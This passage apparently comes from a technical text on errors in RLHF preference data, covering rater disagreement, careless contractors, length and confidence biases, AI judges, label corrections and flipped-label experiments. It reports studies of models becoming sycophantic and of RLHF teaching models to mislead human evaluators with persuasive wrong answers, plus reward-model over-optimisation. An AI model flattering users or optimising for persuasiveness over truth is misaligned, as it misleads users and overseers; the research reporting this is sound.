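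One choice from each rater can't distinguish the populations, but a second label from each would. The firm raters would always repeat their choice, while the mild leaners would repeat theirs only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Asking raters how strongly they feel would also help, since the firm raters should report strong preferences, some in each direction.

With three answers, a single score can even contradict the majority. Add a compromise, with one sympathetic sentence followed by a brisk plan. Sixty raters rank the answers warm, compromise, blunt, and forty rank them compromise, blunt, warm. If the dataset compares every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores satisfy this equation for each answer $i$:

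$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of raters who choose answer $i$ over answer $j$. The left-hand side rises with an answer's score, so the answer with the largest total on the right gets the highest score. The warm answer's total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The compromise's total is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, because every rater prefers it to the blunt answer, whose total is 0.4. The compromise therefore scores about 0.3 points higher than the warm answer, even though 60% of raters prefer the warm answer to the compromise.

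Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, when comparisons cover all pairs evenly, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, a candidate gets a point for each rival a voter ranks below it. The result seems sensible in this example because nobody ranks the compromise last, but if the blunt answer is left out of the data, the warm answer comes first with the same raters. The developer's choice of which answers to compare can therefore decide which group's preferences prevail.

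Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models score contested pairs. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and measured the probability each one gave to the answer it scored higher in new pairs. The figures below are the averages for the MultiPref models.

| Pairs in the MultiPref test set | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
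| Raters diverged | 80% | 66% |
| Raters had strong preferences in both directions | 82% | 69% |

The first column is not very surprising, because taking the majority choice removes the disagreement before training. Training on every label made the model less confident in general, but no less confident on diverging pairs than on agreed ones. The HelpSteer2 models did slightly better. When they were trained on majority choices, their confidence fell from 75% on agreed pairs to 72% on diverging ones. An AI judge had the same problem on MultiPref, naming a winner for 73% of agreed pairs and 74% of diverging ones.

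Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. Zhang and colleagues built a version that predicts an average score and a spread, and also learns from how strongly raters preferred one answer to the other. They tested whether models could identify which of two pairs of answers raters had disagreed about, where guessing succeeds half the time. The new model succeeded 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, while the ordinary reward models they trained scored between 44% and 49%. Their model ranked answers about as accurately as the ordinary models did, but it still misses much of the disagreement.

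### Can a better noise model settle the argument?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the statistical tools already available for unreliable raters would treat every problem as a different amount of noise. For example, a Bradley–Terry model with extra parameters for each rater and each item could in principle absorb any pattern in the inconsistencies, but it would miss a difference between kinds of label. A label with no preference behind it contains nothing to learn, while one that depends on the wording contains something to learn as long as the wording stays fixed. They add that the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were also more lenient, so their errors don't cancel out.

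The leniency point is the weaker part of the reply, since a model could include a parameter for each rater's leniency. The harder problem is that, in a dataset with no repeated questions, a careless rater who often disagrees with the majority can look the same as one who belongs to a minority with firm views. Repeated questions would let a richer model tell them apart. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that a rater who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. The two sides are closer than they first appear, because both need more than one label per person.

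Repeating a question can't reveal every kind of misunderstanding. One rater may always read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as practical. Each will make the same choice every time, so detecting these different readings requires interviews with raters, or a comparison of how different groups answer several related questions.

### Correct, clarify or represent both

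When raters disagree because one of them missed a factual error, the developer should check the facts and correct the label. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked for an efficient algorithm to find a generator of a mathematical group. One answer named Pollard's rho algorithm and the other named the sieve of Eratosthenes, but both algorithms solve other problems. Neither answer should be preferred, so the right correction may be to drop the pair or write a better answer.

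When a rater has no real opinion about an item (a "non-attitude"), there is no correct label to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding these labels or giving them less weight. To find them, they suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 bill.

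The remedy for an unclear question depends on who asked it. When raters disagree about what "helpful" means, the developer should rewrite the instructions or ask about accuracy and warmth separately. When the user's own request is ambiguous, as with the PostgreSQL server, the assistant can ask what the user meant or cover both readings. Current tests may discourage asking. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings, but 6.9 to answers that asked for clarification. They also looked at the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real user requests. In six of these, one model asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost five times.

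When raters hold firmly different views, the data should keep both. The assistant can then adapt length, formatting and tone to each user, because giving one person a short answer doesn't affect someone who likes long ones. Refusals are harder, because if half the raters think an answer is dangerous, giving it only to the users who want it does not meet the objection. Zhang and colleagues mention one possible policy of refusing whenever any user thinks the assistant should. That policy gives a single objector a veto, and even if the raters are consistent, the developer still has to decide whether that is fair.

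## Which errors do people and AI judges repeat?

People and AI judges both make consistent mistakes, such as favoring the more confident answer. Repeating a question can reveal a rater who answers at random, but it doesn't reveal consistent mistakes, because the rater makes the same one each time.

### Careless labels and sabotage

Some wrong labels come from people who don't do the job at all. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. They score several versions of a reply from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. About a week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some contractors on OpenAI projects had used AI to do their work. Two of the three contractors he interviewed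 said people had been fired for it, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, a company that supplies some of these contractors, told him that it bans AI use and removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer.

The ban is well documented, since Cox obtained internal instructions and Mercor confirmed it. It is much less clear how often people break the ban, because the contractors spoke anonymously, the report gives no error rate, and one confession of sabotage doesn't show how many others do the same.

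The damage from raters who don't do the job depends on what they do instead. Suppose 73% of honest raters prefer the warm answer to the panicking user. If 5% of all raters choose at random, the warm answer's share falls to about 72%. If that 5% always pick the answer they think is worse, it falls to about 71%. If they paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice, the share might barely change, but their labels carry the chatbot's biases and the dataset records them as human.

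Diligent raters can also produce poor labels if their instructions are bad. One Project Lily reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions could push their labels in a consistent direction. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect and leaves the claim for others to test.

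### Answers that agree with the user

Even attentive raters are biased in predictable ways. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found agreement with the user's beliefs to be among the best predictors of which answer people choose. If the panicking user adds that rehearsing only makes things worse, raters may choose an answer that agrees, even if practice would help.

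Many later papers assumed that assistants become sycophantic because of preference labels. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this on three small families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They gave every copy three tests. The figures below are the percentages of sycophantic answers just before and just after preference training.

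| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, rises and falls nearly cancelled out, and the average increase was 0.3 points. The models were already strongly sycophantic when preference training began, after learning from ordinary text and imitating example answers.

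The labels lean towards agreement, though. Yang and colleagues found a pattern in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and confirmed that strengthening or weakening it could change how sycophantic the model's answers were. They measured how strongly each training text triggers this pattern. In all three model families, chosen answers triggered it more than rejected ones. But the example answers used for imitation triggered it about as much as the preference data did in two of the three families, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

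Other findings also suggest that models may learn sycophancy partly from the example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models at different stages of training. Models without post-training rarely gave up a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained model sometimes did. Yang and colleagues had found high rates even before post-training, from 59% to 78%, so the two studies disagree about where the habit starts. Models often produce malformed answers before post-training, which makes them hard to score. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a 2026 experiment in which training five models to imitate warmer conversations, without preference labels, made them affirm users' false beliefs about 40% more.

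This evidence doesn't completely rule out the raters as a source of the bias. Larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the raters' bias may have entered through those answers. Nobody outside the leading companies can repeat the test on those companies' models. OpenAI evidently thinks ratings can at least reduce the problem. After complaints that GPT-4o was too sycophantic, it had the Project Lily contractors train ChatGPT to be less so, according to the internal documents that Cox saw.

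### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. They gave several models hidden instructions to write hesitantly or authoritatively, or to use simple or technical language. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the 1,500 answers, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the writing was. The researchers also checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

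The crowdworkers overlooked factual errors in general, and overlooked more of them when the answer sounded authoritative. They reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the hesitant answers. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation doesn't establish causation, since good answers may simply sound more assured. The hidden instructions are better evidence of causation because they changed the tone deliberately. Hosking and colleagues used their own checks to account for any accompanying change in accuracy, though they admit those checks were not strictly unbiased.

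A separate experiment on 900 answers compared the errors that one group marked with the quality scores that another group gave. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The experiment also included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly called these irrelevant, but also marked more factual errors in them, even though their instructions said to judge facts independently of the prompt. A bad first impression evidently affected their other judgements. So when developers ask raters about accuracy separately because "helpful" is ambiguous, the accuracy ratings will still partly reflect what raters think of the rest of the answer.

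### Answers that raters cannot check

Confident wording does the most harm when the rater has no practical way to check the content. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers to programming problems and to questions about long texts. People approved more of the models' wrong answers after preference training than before, although the models had not become better at the tasks. The training had rewarded answers that persuaded people, and on hard problems persuasiveness was easier to improve than correctness.

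Hosking and colleagues describe an earlier case outside preference training. Kabir and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones. People preferred ChatGPT's answer 39% of the time, although 52% of its answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to the answers' chatty, wordy style.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking, labels from experts, and grounding answers in retrieved sources. Companies may also split the checking between teams. Tom's Hardware says the Project Lily reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes, and infers that at least one other team checks accuracy. If so, a reviewer's high score shows little more than that the answer was relevant and had the right tone, and a reward model trained only on those scores would learn little about whether an answer is true.

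### Length

Raters also tend to choose longer answers, but the tendency can be slight. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined human preference data in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. In most pairs, the two answers were nearly the same length.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. If people pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 52% of the time, the reward model scores the longer one only 0.08 points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, further training can multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 2.2. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) in which preference training greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the data.

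Removing the effect of length altogether would be a mistake, because some prompts need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Bu and colleagues (2025) examined two ways of weakening the link between length and score. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that penalising one bias can push training towards others, and it names agreement with the user and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes for length. In *BA-DPO* (2026), correcting for length left a second bias in place. The method adds a term to the DPO model for each rater's attraction to a particular feature, such as length, and then corrects for that attraction. The developer has to name each feature in advance, so the method can't remove a bias that nobody has thought of.

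### The errors of AI judges

AI judges share the human preference for longer answers and make some errors of their own. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that AI judges can favour the answer shown first, the longer answer, and answers from models similar to themselves. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still lists these three as the standard examples of such errors.

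The order of the answers is the easiest of the three to deal with. Suppose the warm answer deserves a lead of $d$ points over the blunt one, and the judge adds a bonus of $b$ points to whichever answer comes first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that it picks the warm answer is

$$\sigma(d+b)\ \text{if the warm answer comes first}, \qquad \sigma(d-b)\ \text{if it comes second}$$

If $d$ and $b$ are both 1, the judge picks the warm answer 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Without the bonus, the judge would pick it 73% of the time in either position. Shuffling the order at random stops the bonus from favouring either answer, but the bonus still adds random error, so the judge picks the warm answer 69% of the time on average instead of 73%.

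Judging every pair in both orders, and keeping only the pairs on which the verdicts match, works better. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds that a matching verdict favours the warm answer are

$$\frac{\sigma(d+b)\,\sigma(d-b)}{\sigma(-d-b)\,\sigma(-d+b)} = e^{2d}$$

The bonus $b$ has dropped out, so it doesn't bias the remaining labels, though it does determine how many remain. In this example, half the pairs get conflicting verdicts, and the developer discards these pairs or records them as ties. The method also overstates the judge's certainty, since 88% of the surviving labels favour the warm answer instead of 73%. AI labels cost less than a cent each, so the second verdict adds little expense. By swapping the answers in a few hundred pairs, a developer can also measure how often a new judge's verdict changes.

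Swapping the order of two answers doesn't correct for biases about length or style, because the order changes neither. A developer can compare answers of similar length, or use a judge from a different model family than the model that wrote the answers. Each of these methods addresses one known bias, and a judge from another family may have other biases.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how often such biases make AI preferences differ from human ones. It varied one feature at a time and compared most people's choices with those of preference models, which can serve as reward models or judges. The two differed in 39.4% of evaluations. This figure isn't an error rate for ordinary pairs, because the test pairs were designed to expose the biases. The paper also examined the data used to train widely used reward models and found the same features unevenly distributed between the answers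 people chose and those they rejected. This suggests that the models learned a slight bias from people's choices and exaggerated it.

### Are human or AI labels more reliable?

Lambert describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as steadier but more biased. This difference matters when a developer can afford several labels per pair. Suppose people err on 25% of pairs, independently of one another, and an AI judge errs on 20%, always on the same pairs. One AI label is then more likely to be right than one human label. But the majority of five people is wrong only about 10% of the time, while five runs of the judge are still wrong 20% of the time. The five runs agree even on the pairs the judge gets wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that a label is correct.

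Human errors are not fully independent either. If most people trust a confident answer, all five raters may miss the same false claim. People also share biases toward longer answers and answers that agree with the user, so the rule's description of human labels as "low-bias" holds best for questions that ordinary raters can judge properly.

Direct comparisons are scarce and hard to interpret. In the Baichuan project, human raters agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and Yan and colleagues report about 64% for a group of AI judges working together. The human figure comes from 209 pairs, so it is uncertain by about six points either way, and chance could explain the whole gap. The judges also date from 2024.

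The choice of standard also affects whether human raters or AI judges score better. When experts set the standard, human raters may have an advantage simply because they share other people's tastes. That advantage is fair if the aim is an assistant that people like, but not if the question is whether a proof is correct. For factual and technical answers, it would be fairer to compare both groups' judgments with independently checked results.

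### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Developers can use human and AI labels together. Xia and colleagues propose using the human labels to measure the AI judge's bias and then subtracting it. If a developer instead trains on all the labels together, a few thousand human labels have little influence among a million AI ones.

Their method needs a large set of $N$ pairs labelled only by the judge and a small set of $n$ pairs labelled by both the judge and people. Write $\ell(\hat z)$ for the DPO loss on a pair with the judge's label, and $\ell(z)$ for the loss on the same pair with the human label. The corrected loss is

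$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{large set}} \ell(\hat z)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{small set}} w\,\big[\ell(\hat z)-\ell(z)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary DPO on the AI labels. The second estimates how much the loss changes because a judge, rather than people, supplied the labels. It is zero wherever the judge and the person agree. Suppose the model gives the warm answer a 1-point lead, and the judge chose the warm answer but the person chose the blunt one. The loss is 0.31 with the judge's label and 1.31 with the person's, so the correction adds 1. The weight $w$ equals 1 if the same model wrote the answers in both sets. Otherwise, it is larger for pairs that more closely resemble those in the large set.

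In a hypothetical dataset, every pair has one warm answer and one blunt one. An AI judge picks the warm answer in 80% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs that people also labelled, the judge picks the warm answer 82% of the time and people pick it 66% of the time.

- The judge overstates the appeal of warmth by 82 − 66 = 16 points.
- The corrected share is 80 − 16 = 64%.
- The score lead that training aims for falls from log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to log(0.64/0.36) = 0.58.

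Using the human figure of 66% alone would be simpler. The correction is worthwhile only if it gives a more precise answer. Whether it does depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual pairs.

| Estimate of the share who prefer warmth | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Corrected, with disagreement on 20% of pairs | ±3.7 points |
| Corrected, with disagreement on 40% of pairs | ±5.4 points |

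With these numbers, the AI labels help only if the disagreement rate is below about a quarter. Above that, measuring the judge's bias adds more uncertainty than the 10,000 extra labels remove. The disagreement rate is also central to Xia and colleagues' theory, because correcting a judge that usually agrees with people takes fewer human labels.

### How well the correction works

Xia and colleagues tested the method on small language models. In their main experiments, they randomly flipped 40% of a set of reference labels to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs. In another experiment, a small model (Qwen3-1.7B) acted as the judge and a larger one (Qwen3-30B) took the place of people. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs. The table gives win rates when the tested models wrote with little randomness. Baselines and evaluators differ between rows,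 so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task and AI labels | DPO on mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO on reference labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, 40% flipped | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, 40% flipped | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% flipped | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed 77% to 92% of the gap between mixed and reference labels in the first three rows, but only 60% in the last, which is the more realistic test. The first three rows use random flips, which favour no feature, although the correction is meant to remove systematic error. A real judge's mistakes depend on the answers, and the correction has to estimate that dependence from a small sample.

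The comparison also omits the option of training on the correctly labelled fifth alone. By the arithmetic of the worked example, a disagreement rate near 40% is high enough for this to match or beat the correction. Without a result for that option, the table can't show that the AI labels helped.

Xia and colleagues tested a second method, which corrects the estimated chance that the trained model's answer beats the reference model's. They tried it on summaries with two models that agreed on 78% of pairs, one of which again stood in for people. The win rate was 77.6% with mixed labels and 79.0% with the correction. It rose to 82.4% when they also gave the "human" labels extra weight, close to the 84.3% from using only those labels. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra weight. Qwen3-30B was the poor judge in this experiment but stood in for people in the earlier one, so "human" here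 means only whichever model the researchers trusted more.

The method also takes the human labels as the target. It can remove a judge's excess preference for long answers, but not the preference people have themselves, and if people miss confidently stated errors, the corrected labels will contain the same mistakes. The small sample also has to be labeled by people without AI help. If some raters secretly consult a chatbot, their labels will match the judge's too often, and the correction will remove too little of the judge's bias.

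## What does a wrong label do to the trained model?

The effect of uncorrected wrong labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors mainly weaken the preference a model learns, while systematic errors make it learn a different one. Most experiments have studied random errors, because researchers can create them by reversing some of the labels in a dataset.

### Random flips shrink the score difference

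Suppose the warm answer to the panicking user deserves a 2-point lead over the blunt one, so raters choose it 88% of the time. A software fault then reverses each recorded choice with probability ε, the flip rate. A label can now favour the warm answer because a rater chose it and the record is right, or because a rater chose the blunt answer and the record is wrong. If $p$ is the share of raters who choose the warm answer, the share of labels in its favour is

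$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With a flip rate of 20%, $q$ is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 73%. The reward model's loss is lowest when its scores reproduce the recorded share, so it learns a lead of log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99 points, instead of 2. The 73% split in the earlier examples can come either from raters who mildly prefer warmth or from raters who strongly prefer it but have a fifth of their labels reversed.

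Rearranging the formula shows what survives:

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

If ε, the probability that a label is flipped, is below one half, the answer that most raters prefer still gets most of the labels, but by a smaller margin. At one half, the labels contain no information about which answer raters prefer, and above one half, the other answer gets most of the labels.

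| Flip rate | Labels for the better answer | Learned lead (true lead 2) | Pairs needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.42 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 73% | 0.99 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 65% | 0.63 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 0.31 | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Large leads shrink by a greater proportion than small ones, because $q$ can never exceed 1 − ε. With 20% flips, the model can't learn a lead of more than log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points from direct comparisons, however much better one answer is. If a dangerous answer should score ten points below a dull one, the model learns a gap of only 1.39.

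Smaller leads also change the assistant less. With $\beta = 1$, a 2-point lead multiplies the odds of the warm answer by 7.4, while a 0.99-point lead multiplies them by 2.7. The developer can undo most of this reduction by halving $\beta$, since only the ratio of score to $\beta$ matters. So with unlimited data, random flips act much like a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model.

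### What flips cost in data

Real datasets are limited, and a smaller majority is harder to tell from chance. A share near 50%, estimated from $n$ labels, has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For the majority to stand out by two standard errors, the developer needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2}$$

If 73% of raters really prefer warmth, that takes 19 labels without flips, 53 with 20% flips and 473 with 40%. The factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ gives the last column of the table. It is approximate for one-sided pairs, where the true multiplier is larger but few labels are needed anyway.

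By the same formula, cutting the flip rate from 20% to 10% helps as much as collecting 78% more labels. A developer who pays $1 per label should be willing to pay up to about $1.78 per label for raters who make half as many random mistakes.

The same factor appears in a theoretical analysis by Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They treated a language model's internal representations of the training examples as points clustered around two directions, one for each verdict. The number of examples needed to keep errors low when the clusters are loose grows at least as fast as

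$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. Looser clusters therefore require more data at every flip rate. The theory covers only the early part of training, before the loss has fallen very far, because developers usually stop long before a model fits its data perfectly.

Im and Li tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related methods. They trained the model to accept or reject statements typical of a certain character, and raised the share of flipped labels from 0% to 50% in steps of 5 points. One character wanted to remove safety precautions, and another was willing to make acausal trades (deals between parties that can't communicate). The model's representations separated the two verdicts more clearly for the second character, and its accuracy on new statements didn't begin to fall steadily until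 a much higher share of labels was flipped. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the verdicts most clearly and was the most robust to flipped labels, while a smaller model did worst on both measures.

These are short statements, each with the same two possible verdicts. Comparisons between two long answers about stress are harder to sort into two clusters, so training on ordinary preference data may tolerate fewer flipped labels.

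### Why models can memorise wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that a model averages over many labels on similar pairs. A large model can also fit each label separately. For a single label, the loss keeps falling as the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one grows, even if the label is wrong.

DPO's weighting of pairs encourages this. Write $m$ for the implicit score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Differentiating the DPO loss shows that the pair's influence on the next update is proportional to

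$$\sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Suppose the model already gives warm answers a 2-point lead. A label that favours the warm answer has $m = 2$ and a weight of 0.12. A flipped label has $m = -2$ and a weight of 0.88, more than seven times as much. If the lead grows to 4 points, the flipped label has 55 times the weight of the correct one. This weighting helps correct the model when it is wrong, but it gives wrong labels just as much weight when the model is right.

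The effect of wrong labels grows during training. Suppose every rater prefers the warm answer, but 20% of the labels have been flipped. At the start, all implicit leads are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the correct 80% easily outweigh the rest and the warm answer's lead increases. As it does, the correct labels lose weight and the flipped ones gain it. At a lead of 1.39 points, their effects cancel out. At 2 points, the flipped labels would have 65% of the total weight and would pull the lead back down.

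Past that point, learning more about warm answers in general can't reduce the loss, but the model can still reduce it by learning details that identify the mislabelled pairs, such as an unusual name in the prompt. It can then favour the blunt answer in just those cases, which amounts to memorising the wrong labels. Its loss on the training data falls, but it may give worse answers to new prompts that share those details. Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss weight pairs in the same way.

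In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how severe the effect of wrong labels can be. They trained a small image model on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with larger digits earning higher scores, and went through the data 100 times. They then measured how often the model ranked the larger digit higher in new pairs. The second row below is a calculation of the accuracy the model would have if its test answers were wrong as often as the flips had made its training labels wrong.

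| | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy if test answers inherited the flips | 89.8% | 81.8% | 73.9% | 65.9% | 58.0% |

The rows nearly match, as one would expect if the model judged each new pair by copying the label of a similar pair it had memorised instead of averaging over many. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because a loss designed for noisy labels reached 70.8% on the data with 40% of the labels flipped.

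It is less clear how much DPO memorises in practice. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *RE-PO* that standard losses can overfit wrong labels, but they support this with older research on classifiers. Preference training is also much shorter than the training in the digit experiment. Im and Li went through their preference data twice, and Nishimori and colleagues went through theirs once when training language models. A model that sees each wrong label only once or twice has less opportunity to memorise it.

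### Systematic error and over-optimisation

If labelling errors are random flips, more data eventually reveals which answer raters prefer, but if the errors are systematic, more data only reinforces the wrong order. Suppose raters would favour the blunt answer by 0.5 points if both answers were equally long, but the warm answer's extra length earns it 0.8 points. Raters then favour the warm answer by 0.3 points and choose it 57% of the time. A majority of ten labels might still favour the blunt answer by chance, but a majority of ten thousand will almost certainly favour the warm one.

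Further training amplifies an error in the reward model and can push the trained model's answers well outside the range that raters compared. If the reward model adds reward for every extra sentence, training will favour longer answers as long as the added reward exceeds the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

Researchers call the result over-optimisation of the reward model. Training keeps raising the reward model's scores, but the quality those scores were meant to represent typically improves at first and then declines.

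Random label errors can also cause over-optimisation, because they leave fixed errors in the finished reward model. If the model overrates an answer by a point, it will do so every time it scores that answer. Suppose an assistant writes 1,024 equally good answers and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-scoring answer will be about 3.2 points above average, entirely because of error. Choosing it does no harm here, since the answers are equally good. But quality falls if the largest errors are on unusual answers, which raters never compared and which strong optimisation is likely to produce.

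In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether inconsistent labels contribute to over-optimisation. They trained versions of Meta's LLaMA 7B on comparisons from three sources: paid crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated raters built from different models and prompts, with 25% of the pool's choices flipped at random. They measured inconsistency by how often a single label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for the crowdworkers, 43% for the simulated pool and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt.

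Win rates rose and then fell with human labels and with the noisy pool, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Win rates did not fall with the GPT-4 labels. The decline was strongest when the simulation had both 13 raters and random flips, but it also seemed to occur with flips alone.

The same GPT-4 prompt both supplied the labels and judged the resulting models in this comparison. If it favoured long answers, longer answers would have raised both the reward scores and the win rate, so no decline would have appeared. The experiment is therefore good evidence that inconsistency can cause over-optimisation, but poor evidence that a consistent judge avoids it.

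Dubois and colleagues also had people compare some of the models with an OpenAI model, Davinci003:

| Labels used in reinforcement learning | Win rate, judged by people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters with 25% flips | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

Training on the noisy pool brought no benefit. The flipped labels may be the reason, but the 13 simulated raters also disagreed with each other, which could have contributed. The crowdworkers were much less consistent than GPT-4, yet their labels produced the best model. The judges were also people, so labels that reflected people's tastes had an advantage, which evidently mattered more than consistency.

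Those preferences included one for longer answers, which the simulated raters shared. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers more than doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the extra text was probably useful, but the increase shows that selection can strongly amplify a single feature.

### How much does each added flip cost?

The most cited measurements come from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used DPO to train T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to continue conversations. A larger model, trained on human preferences, supplied the correct labels and later judged the answers. The researchers corrupted the labels in three ways:

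- They reversed choices at a fixed rate.
- They drew choices from the Bradley–Terry model with added randomness, which produces more errors on close pairs.
- They added a random error to each answer's score before comparing the two.

In the paper's full results, an extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%. Losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only above 40%. The abstract reports that 10 more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, and later authors have repeated this without the conditions attached to it. Cao and colleagues, for instance, write of "drops of tens of percentage points" from a 10-point increase.

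This pattern fits the arithmetic. Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20% multiplies the number of pairs needed by 1.8, but raising it from 40% to 45% multiplies that number by 4. The trained model still beat the model it started from at 45% noise, but did worse when the labels were completely random. Gao and colleagues also found that a higher $\beta$ didn't help and sometimes hurt, which makes sense if flipped labels already act like a stronger penalty.

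The most damaging range of noise rates may be uncommon in practice. Gao and colleagues put the usual noise rate at 20% to 40%, but they count every disagreement with a reference label as an error, including differences of taste. By the rough calculation earlier, random errors affect about 16% of the labels in OpenAI's early datasets and 25% in Anthropic's. At those rates, a few more random mistakes should do only moderate damage.

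At the same error rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm. But all three were random and none favoured a feature such as length or flattery, so the kind of error may still matter in other cases.

Nishimori and colleagues found smaller losses with DPO, which they used as a baseline for their own method. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answers were more helpful than reference answers.

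| Labels flipped | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

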